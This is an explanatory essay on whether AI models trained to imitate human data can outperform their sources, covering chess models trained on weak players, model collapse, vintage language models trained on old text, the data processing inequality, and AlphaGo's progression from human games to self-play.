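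The theory also covers specialists who know their own field and guess elsewhere. If 100 of them, each from a different field, take an exam of four-option questions drawn equally from those fields, each scores about 26%. A model that imitates them all averages their answers, giving the correct answer a probability of 25.75% and each wrong answer 24.75%, so its top choice is always right. But the margin is only one percentage point. If the 99 non-specialists on a question chose one particular wrong answer 27% of the time instead of 25%, the model would favor that answer. A low temperature should therefore make a model repeat popular misconceptions more reliably.

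When the only teacher is skilled and consistent, voting has few errors to remove. Zhao, Yu and Bossens (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, instead gave agents bonuses for trying actions with uncertain results and for visiting situations that the demonstrations had missed. The agents outscored the expert on Atari video games and simulated physical control tasks, but partly by exploring, which goes beyond imitation.

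### Learning chess from weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several models with 50 million parameters on game records from Lichess, a free chess site. The records from January to October 2023 contain about a billion games, but each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of each game one character at a time, without being given the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

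Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues also give a more exact figure of about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Neither model exceeded its cap at high temperatures, as the theory predicts. Under the usual rating formula, a lead of 450 points means an expected score of about 93%, so the model capped at 1000 would be the clear favourite against anyone whose games it had seen. The researchers had rated Stockfish by playing it against bots that imitate people, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points, much too small to explain the gain.

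They also looked at where the improvement came from. Over 100 games by the model capped at 1000, they compared each move chosen at the low temperature with 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. The gains were concentrated in a minority of positions, as one would expect if weak players play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. The model picked Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%, but it was still weak and should lose more games than it wins against the lowest of the three Stockfish levels.

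The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its data were less diverse. They measured how widely players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times, and found the most variety below 1000 and the least in the games capped at 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. Stronger players would then share more of their weaknesses, and voting cannot remove shared weaknesses.

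This is plausible, but three datasets are not enough to establish it. The datasets differ in skill as well as in diversity, and the measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely recur. Following a game from text alone is also hard, and a model with 50 million parameters may be too small to play much above 1500, regardless of whose games it trains on. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

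A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the role of diversity more directly. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. But the skill of the people who wrote those models' training data is unknown, so this can't show that the models surpassed them.

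The chess result refutes the best-contributor ceiling, at least in one game and for weak players. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it shows little about originality. They write that low temperature removes errors, and that they have no evidence of novel abstract reasoning or of solutions a human expert could not devise. In their theory, a vote can only select a move that at least one of the experts already plays.

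### Finding the right expert, and combining several

Real experts write more about some subjects than others. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that they write equally often about everything, and without it, ordinary sampling can outperform them. In the earlier example, the cardiologist and the tax lawyer each score 90% in their own field and 30% in the other, or 60% overall. If the cardiologist wrote 90% of the medical text and the lawyer wrote 90% of the tax text, a model sampled at a temperature of 1 would score 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84% in each field, beating both experts' overall scores without any vote.

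For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that this requires

E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected score on question x, g is that expert's share of the text about x, and E is the average over the test. In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. Writing on cryptography probably meets this condition more often than writing on diets.

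Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for an imitator to transcend its sources:

- **Skill denoising** is the voting described above, and works when experts make different errors on the same questions.
- **Skill selection** means reproducing the answer of whichever expert knows the subject.
- **Skill generalisation** means answering a question that none of the experts can answer, by combining what several of them know.

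They tested all three in an invented world of about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Its structure came from the database Wikidata, but a language model made up the names, so no pretrained model could already know the facts. Simulated experts each knew part of this world and wrote paragraphs of simple statements such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and then asked the models to complete the statements.

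For denoising, each expert knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 such experts got more than 80% right when it always gave its top choice, but only about 20% at a temperature of 1. For selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, but its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they did not know.

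Generalisation, which required the model to combine facts known to different experts, was harder. A typical question asked which award the screenwriter of a certain film had received, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew which award the writer had won. To train the model to answer such questions, the researchers included up to 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts. Accuracy on questions that combined two experts' knowledge rose steadily with the number of examples, but only to 34%, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. The model could recall the individual facts almost perfectly, so in most cases it seems that it could recall both but failed to connect them. Rewording the individual facts in several ways raised accuracy to 37%.

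Accuracy improved much more, to above 60%, when the model wrote down the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter before the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalisation into selection, because each step is a question that some expert can answer.

They also offer a theory of when a model should learn to combine facts. Memorising the two-step examples takes one entry per example. A general rule that looks up one fact and then another takes one entry per fact, plus a fixed number of entries for the rule itself. A learner biased towards simple solutions should therefore adopt the rule once the examples outnumber the facts by more than that fixed number. The experiment had 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the theory predicts that the model should have learned the rule, unless the rule itself takes a large number of entries. The model's 34% result suggests that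 real networks are less biased towards simplicity than the theory assumes, or are biased towards a different kind of simplicity.

Strictly speaking, a correct answer to one of these questions exceeds collective knowledge, since nobody in the invented world had worked it out, though anyone who knew both facts could have. Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery". The experts were also artificial, and their errors were random by design, so the experiment shows that these mechanisms work when their conditions hold, but not how often ordinary web text meets those conditions.

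### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more intelligence than its author had. Suppose a web page lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes themselves. The author only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, a model has to predict a scientist's results from the description of the method, while the scientist only had to report them. An author may also spend hours on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

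Predicting human mistakes is another example, because a model may need to know more than a person does to predict which errors that person will make. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who correctly guesses the errors of the person she plays. She would make many errors in her performance without necessarily being as error-prone as that person.

The argument is right about what training rewards. The loss falls whenever predictions improve, and that would not change if a model matched the smartest author. Predicting authors well can therefore take more ability than they have.

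Yudkowsky also claimed that the models' training task is harder than being a human. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that human brains also predict their sensory input, and that the ability needed to do either kind of prediction perfectly is not capped at the human level. Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks is not very informative without specifying how well each must be done. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the claim that imitation cannot make a system smarter than the people it imitates, and agreed that the more general comparison would be false.

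The larger weakness is that training can reward an ability that no model ever acquires. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT obviously would not factor large numbers. Another commenter saw no reason to think that networks of a realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could become such good predictors. Training also puts little pressure on a model to learn abilities that rarely improve its predictions. Lists of factored numbers are a tiny share of the web, so learning to factor would barely reduce the average loss. Some of the remaining error has nothing to do with ability, because authors often choose arbitrarily between equally good words.

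A commenter also raised an argument from the AI researcher Yann LeCun that a model can be excellent at predicting the next token and still may not write a good long answer. Its training text comes from people, but when it generates text it has to continue from its own words. If it wrongly writes in a chess analysis that the queen has been captured, it may continue as though this were true, and its text may become less and less like its training data. Another reader replied that people make such mistakes too, but go back and fix them. The severity of the problem therefore depends on how well a model can detect its errors.

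A chess experiment comes close to testing the comparison with the actress. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts what a player of a given rating would do, including the player's mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, in the network's internal activity. The classifiers' accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly changed with the rating. Maia-2 still represented the threats when it played as a beginner, but did not act on them.

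Next they retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal activity into moves and contains 8.2% of the parameters. On positions not used in this training, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. In a separate test, amplifying features related to the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7%, while amplifying random features gave 16.3%.

A model's ordinary output may therefore understate what it has learned. But Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which Maia-2 already found the best move at its highest skill setting, and used those moves as the targets for retraining. They recovered knowledge that the model already uses when it imitates its strongest players, and did not test whether it had learned anything those players don't know.

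Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for text whose content depends on facts about the world, such as the results sections of papers. When the content depends on what the writer believes, a model that predicts it better also reproduces the writer's mistakes, and someone still has to find a way to extract the model's underlying knowledge.

### Asking for someone better than anyone in the data

In March 2023, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever suggested asking a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but predicting ordinary people well means understanding the thoughts, feelings and ideas that produce their behaviour. He argued that a model with this understanding could extrapolate to someone more able than any of them, "not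 indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

This requires the model to learn how ability affects what people do, adjust to the level of ability a prompt specifies, and extend the pattern correctly beyond the highest level it has seen.

Models can learn to estimate the skill of the people they imitate. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) examined a model trained only on the text of chess games. From the model's internal activity, a simple classifier could predict whether the players were rated below 1550 or above 2050, much more accurately than it could from an untrained network's. The model had apparently learned to estimate skill because this helped it predict the next character.

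However, asking a model for more skill does not always produce it. *ChessGPT* (2023) reported that its language models, which had trained on chess games and writing about chess, played much the same when the prompt named different ratings. Maia-2 responds strongly to the rating, but its developers built the rating in as a separate input. Even then, the highest setting only makes the model imitate the strongest group in its data. A similar setting in a chatbot would be very useful because it would raise the output from average to expert level, but the output would not exceed the best contributor's.

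The doubtful step in Sutskever's argument is extrapolation. When human writing describes what a genius said, either a real genius said it or an ordinary author made it up. A model that matches this text will continue "the wisest person who ever lived replied" with what authors typically write for wise characters. The training data contain no record of a person far beyond human ability, so the loss does not favour a correct extrapolation over a convincing caricature. Any correct extrapolation would have to come from the way the network happens to generalise. Sutskever later discussed with Patel why models generalise worse than people do, which is a serious problem for his earlier argument because it relies on that generalisation.

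Some evidence suggests that extrapolation can work when the data include scores. Zhang and colleagues point to Decision Transformer, a 2021 system that learned from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. When researchers asked it for a higher score than any in the data, it could outperform the best attempt it had seen. It may have done this partly by combining good stretches of different attempts, which would be closer to skill generalisation than to imagining a better player. Most human writing also has no score, and asking for wisdom in a prompt is a much vaguer instruction than specifying a number.

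Chess offers a cleaner test. Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2, represents a player's rating as a point on a straight line between a learned "weak" end at 0 and a learned "strong" end at 5000, far above any human. A researcher could set the rating to 3500 and see whether the model plays better than the people it learned from. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the rating from 700 to 2500 and found that as it rose, the computation behind a move shifted steadily towards later layers of the network, so the rating evidently changes how the model works out its moves. But this range lies within Maia-3's training data, so the experiment does not show whether the moves would keep improving beyond it.

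## Can a model reach knowledge that its data do not contain?

Voting, selection and combination all draw on things that somebody in the data already did or knew. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing cannot get more out of data than the data contain. The theorem restricts models much less than people often assume when they cite it to argue that models can go no further than what people in the data did or knew.

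### The data processing inequality

Let W be some fact about the world, X the data that people collected about it, and Y anything that a program computes from X alone. Then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a patient has an even chance of having an infection, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. The result carries 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle the question. A language model could rephrase the result or write a thousand imaginary case notes from it, and together these would still carry at most 0.53 bits. A second test, with errors independent of the first, would bring the total to 0.74, because it is a new observation.

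The inequality compares a model with its whole dataset, so it applies to the collective-knowledge ceiling but not to the best-contributor ceiling. The chess model that outplayed everyone in its data did not violate the inequality. Together, the games of many weak players contained good evidence about which moves were best, and sampling at low temperature let the model use it.

Even there, the theorem has two limits. It applies only when Y comes from X alone, so it does not cover a system that runs an experiment or reads a sensor. It also ignores how much computation is needed to get Y from X. The clues of a sudoku determine its solution, so by this measure the completed grid contains no information beyond the clues, even though finding it takes work. In the same sense, a proof adds nothing to its axioms. For example, Euclid's postulates already implied every theorem that anyone has since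 proved from them.

Computation cannot show which theory is right when several fit all the existing data equally well. In 1911 Albert Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Four years later, his finished theory of general relativity roughly doubled the figure. A computer could derive either figure from the corresponding assumptions, but astronomers had to measure the bending, during the eclipse of 1919, to find out which was right.

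### Information for a learner with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to measure what computation adds. Their starting point is that the standard theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom a puzzle and its solution are the same thing. They instead consider every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and pick the one that minimises

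|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the expected number of bits needed to record the data using the program's predictions. The data's *epiplexity* is the length of the winning program. It measures how much structure a learner with this much computing power can find and store, while the other term measures what still looks random to that learner.

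A file of random passwords has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that assigns equal odds to everything. A file that repeats "01" a million times also has almost none, because a short program predicts it perfectly. Software and ordinary prose have more. For neural networks, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity roughly as the area between the loss curve and its final level, which requires only the record of a training run. By this measure, a network that keeps improving for a long time has absorbed a lot.

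One of their experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 such rules. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row and the rule determine the final row, so under any rule the final row contains no new information for an observer with unlimited computing power.

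The programs for the three rules were nearly the same length and ran for the same number of steps, but the language models learned very different amounts from their output. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, which the models soon predicted about as well as possible, having learned little. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively noise to them. On rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly as training went on, and the measured epiplexity was high. Synthetic data are therefore neither always worthless nor always as good as other data. Finzi and colleagues suggest generating such data with transformations that are hard to undo, since a learner gains little from one with a quick and simple inverse.

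Another of their experiments tests whether a model trained to match a distribution can learn more than the process that produced it. They generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow another. The model saw part of each table and then had to predict the sequence. The generating program only had to look up the probabilities, but to predict well the model had to estimate the hidden entries from the symbols it had seen so far. Its final loss matched the best achievable by using the visible entries and estimating the hidden ones, so it had learned a method of inference that the generating program did not contain. This is a small, controlled example of Yudkowsky's claim that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

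Epiplexity measures how much learnable structure data contain, whether or not that structure is useful or true. A flight simulator with the wrong air resistance could generate data full of learnable structure that does not match real flight. This is one way to put Sutton's objection to synthetic data. Games avoid the problem because their rules are complete, so everything a program works out from them is true of the game.

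### Training on a model's own output

When each model learns from text written by the model before it, each generation adds a link to the chain from W to X to Y. Information about the original data can then only stay the same or fall. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that this information does fall, and that rare cases disappear first.

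Finite samples are enough to cause this loss, even if the model has no faults. Suppose one sentence in every thousand mentions some unusual fact, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences that the previous one wrote. The first sample has a 37% chance of missing the fact. A model that matches its sample exactly would then give the fact a probability of zero, and no later generation could recover it. By the tenth generation, the fact has about an 84% chance of having disappeared. The frequency of common facts hardly changes, so the text may still look normal.

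Real networks assign some probability to things they have not seen, which slows the loss, but they also fit their data imperfectly, and those errors accumulate. Low sampling temperatures, which remove uncommon blunders from a chess model's play, also remove uncommon truths and so speed up the loss. If a rare true statement has a probability of 0.001 and its only competitor has 0.999, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces the rare statement's probability to about one in a million.

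Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The experiment discarded the human text after the first generation, which developers have no reason to do, yet news reports took the result as a forecast for an internet full of AI text. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in each generation's training set, the models deteriorated only slightly.

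Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, let the data accumulate, so that each model trained on the original text plus everything its predecessors had written. When they trained language models on short stories, loss rose over the generations if new text replaced old, and did not if they kept both. The unusual-fact example shows why. Each new batch is a smaller share of a growing pool, so the sampling error it adds shrinks as well. If the first batch of human text has error variance v, then after n generations the variance is at most

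v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65v, however many generations follow. With replacement it starts out growing by about v each time. The fact also cannot vanish, provided it was in the human text to begin with, because that text is still in the pool.

Developers can also check a model's output before training on it. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems, and a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 79% are correct. If a model trained on these also gets 79% right, 97% of the solutions accepted by the same checker will be correct. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that training on raw output worsened both transformers computing the eigenvalues of matrices and language models summarising news. Discarding wrong answers or keeping the best of several guesses prevented the decline.

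These results suggest that collapse is an avoidable mistake in handling data, but both remedies have limits. Keeping human text requires knowing which text is human, which is becoming harder for pages written since 2022. A checker filters out errors, but it cannot restore a correct and unusual solution that the model has stopped producing.

### Models that have read only old text

A more direct test of whether a model can go beyond its data is to hide a discovery from it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This is a good test case because most of the observations needed for the theory had been made by then. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and physicists knew that objects of different weights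 fall at the same rate.

Several groups have trained "vintage" models of this kind. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest described so far, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. It can't be used to answer Hassabis's question, because general relativity was already famous by 1930. Its developers say later advances could serve as tests, including the helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they have not yet reported results on any of these.

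They did measure how improbable later events are under talkie. They recorded its loss, in bits per byte of text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose for events after 1930, most noticeably those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This helps check that the cutoff worked, but it is an ambiguous measure of foresight. A model trained on text up to 1930 would give a description of a satellite launch a low probability partly because of the description's vocabulary, even if it gave space travel itself a high probability.

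Levine and colleagues tested this question more directly by showing vintage models a few functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asking for new ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though the share rose slowly with scale. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That takes some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, in a language that did not exist when talkie's training text was written. But the prompt supplied the examples of Python, and talkie changed only one character.

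The model closest to Hassabis's date may be TypewriterLM, which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. It has 7.24 billion parameters. They also compared several vintage models with modern ones on standard tests, including two sets of school science questions, where guessing scores about 25%:

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier science questions | Harder science questions |
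|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 and tested it on four physics problems. The model does no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so we can't learn much from its failures on the physics problems, and a promising phrase in one of its answers would be hard to distinguish from luck.

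Models trained on old text score below modern ones partly because some test questions concern things nobody knew when that text was written. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model that had the same design and used the same amount of computation, but was trained on web text. Talkie came close to that model on basic language and arithmetic. It trailed further on tests of knowledge, but removing the anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap. They suspect that bad transcription explains some of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%.

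### Why these tests settle little so far

The most obvious problem is size. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training talkie took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly one five-hundredth of what Meta used for Llama 3-70B in 2024. In April 2026, talkie's developers were training a successor at the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's model from 2020) and hoped to release it that summer, but it does not appear to have come out by early October. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train something like the original ChatGPT. But the supply of old text is fixed, and a trillion tokens is a small fraction of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated for public text today. So if a vintage model fails, someone may always be able to reply that a larger one would have succeeded.

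If a model did succeed, the answer might have leaked into its training data. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that such leaks can come from a 1925 book with a preface added in 1960, or from a wrong date in a library catalogue. The same article reports that talkie called a second world war unlikely, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A model can therefore appear ignorant of an event and still contain traces of it, so a few such conversations don't show that its training data contain nothing from after the cutoff.

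Talkie's developers removed documents whose wording a classifier flagged as anachronistic. Such a classifier may also discard genuine old texts that were ahead of their time, and stricter filtering could discard more of them. A discovery would be most likely to build on these texts.

Modern knowledge can also enter after pretraining, when developers train the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after this stage. In a test of whether a model can discover general relativity, a judge trained on the theory might reward answers that lean towards it. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this problem by building each training response from the words of a single pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function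 words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote some of the questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

The prompt is harder to fix, because whoever writes it knows the answer. Someone who asks a model trained on text up to 1900 why the energy of electrons knocked out of a metal depends on the colour of the light, and not on its brightness, has picked the anomaly that mattered from thousands of unexplained results. Physicists at the time had to make that choice themselves. Leaving out the hint doesn't help if the model then has no reason to think about electrons. A fair test would probably have to score many of the model's proposals, including the wrong ones, on problems it picked itself.

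In Hassabis's version, a model might also fail to discover general relativity just because its training data lack the relevant physics, a problem that better filtering would not solve. Einstein published in German, and the geometry he needed came from papers in German, French and Italian. TypewriterLM's corpus is English, with 97.7% from digitised books in Harvard's library and 0.13% from scientific papers.

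### Discovery in disguise

Another approach is to take a modern model trained on the history of science and disguise that history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) did this with an open-weight OpenAI model of 20 billion parameters. In each trial, the model was given two rival accounts of a problem and had to identify the one that reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. Three of the five cases came from history, and the researchers constructed the other two. The model was given each case with its real names, then with every identifier replaced, and then also without statistics on how well each account fitted the data.

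| Case | Named | Disguised | Disguised, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers conclude that in these five cases the model behaves as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging it, and they do not generalise beyond these cases. They attribute the exception, relativity, to its formula, which is recognisable from the algebra even when the symbols are renamed.

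The constructed cases don't fit this explanation well. The model can hardly have read about episodes that the researchers made up, yet it got 83% of them right when they had names. Names presumably help in other ways, since a word like "dust" or "mass" conveys a lot of physics. On the disguised versions of the same cases, the model got six of 24 right (25%), which is worse than guessing would usually do. The overall figure of 48% is therefore an average of one perfect score, two near chance and one below it. It would help to know how physicists do on the disguised versions, because replacing every name removes much of what a person would use to judge. The experiment is good evidence that a model's fluency about famous discoveries makes its judgement look better than it is, but it has too few cases to show how much judgement the model has.

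Picking the better of two theories is also much easier than thinking of one. In a 1952 letter, Einstein drew scientific thought as a cycle from sense experience to a system of axioms, from the axioms to their consequences, and from those back to experience. Logic leads from the axioms to their consequences, but he thought that no logical path led from experience to the axioms, and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump. Some philosophers of science argue that language models cannot make this jump. They grant that a model given Einstein's assumptions might work out general relativity, but hold that it could not have found the assumptions, because in 1911 there were too few relevant experiments to infer them from.

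Einstein had no more experiments than anyone else, however. The scarcity of data shows that he did something other than generalise from observations, but not that a machine could not do the same. Showing that would require an account of what the jump consists of. If it consists of proposing many unusual assumptions and rejecting those with bad consequences, a model that can do both has at least a crude version of it, though how often it would propose a good assumption remains an open question. If the jump is something else, it is hard to say what experiment would detect it.

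Some new concepts in particle physics were consequences of what physicists already knew, and computation can reach knowledge of that kind. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examines eight new concepts that went into the Standard Model, the current theory of particles and forces, and finds that four of them answered no experimental puzzle of the kind its own discovery software looks for. Physicists introduced charm, for instance, so that certain reactions would cancel out, and the Higgs boson kept calculated probabilities from becoming impossible at high energies. In each case a theorem showed that the existing theory needed something more, and experimenters found the particle years or decades later. The paper argues that a machine would need a formal theory in which to prove such theorems. Proof checkers already provide one in mathematics, but the paper's researchers know of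 no discovery system that has one for physics.

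## How did programs surpass people at Go and chess?

Google DeepMind's Go programs offer the clearest comparison of imitation with experience, because the same researchers trained some on human games and others without any. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. A strong program has to estimate which moves are worth examining and who is ahead in positions it has no time to play out.

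### AlphaGo began with human games

The original AlphaGo learned in two stages, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). First, a policy network, which assigns a probability to each move, learned to predict human moves in 30 million positions from the online server KGS. On positions it had not seen, it predicted the human player's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

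In the second stage, a copy of this network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The winner of each game scored +1 and the loser −1, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original network, which had learned only by imitation.

Self-play also provided data that human games could not. When the researchers trained a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, on KGS games, it memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They then had the improved copy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. A value network trained on these positions had almost the same error on games it had seen (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

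During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search, which explores possible continuations and keeps an average of how well each one turns out. The search worked better with move suggestions from the network trained to imitate people than with those from the stronger copy. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, worked better when it learned from the stronger copy's games. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

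### AlphaGo Zero began with random moves

The next program used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero a single network that produces both a set of move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v, between −1 and 1. Its parameters started at random, and it improved by repeating four steps:

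1. The network looks at a position and proposes moves.
2. A tree search improves on the proposals. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a promising line to a new position for the network to evaluate. The share of simulations that pass through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which usually favours much stronger moves than p does.
3. The program chooses its moves from π and plays both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
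4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The loss for each position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a, and the last term discourages large parameters. The middle term is the same cross-entropy that developers minimise in pretraining, with the search's choices in place of human ones. AlphaGo Zero therefore still learns partly by imitation, but it imitates a stronger player, namely itself with time to search. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 10%, but 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations go through B because the positions after it look better. Training then pulls B's probability up towards 62.5%, and later searches start from that better guess.

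This loop could get stuck if the network never proposed a good move. To prevent this, the program mixed random noise, weighted at 25%, into the network's proposals at the start of each search. Each newly trained network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network before replacing it in self-play.

AlphaGo Zero's first run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. A person playing five games a day would need about 2,700 years to play as many. The version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero was stronger than that version after 36 hours, and after 72 hours it won a match against it by 100 games to 0.

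The score exaggerates the benefit of dropping human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that two of the design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

### Worse predictions, better play

For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained a network of the same design for three days on human moves from KGS. It predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network. The human-trained network played better at first, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

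According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won the professional games, but the table of results shows the reverse, with errors of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-play one. If the table is right, self-play was better training for predicting the winners of human games than human games were. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human data, to avoid the memorisation they had seen before. The KGS games used for training were also played by amateurs, and a network trained on professional games might have done better.

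The stronger network was worse at predicting human moves because the two networks had different training targets. A network that learns from human moves lowers its loss by reproducing common human mistakes. The other network learned from moves chosen by a search. When the search finds a better move than the common mistake, training makes the network less likely to choose the mistake, and therefore worse at predicting what people would play in that position.

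Stronger play does not always look less human. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, was much stronger than the three-day version and correctly predicted slightly more professional moves (51.3%). Where people already play well, a stronger program will often choose the same moves. Among networks trained only on human moves, small improvements in prediction had also brought large improvements in play.

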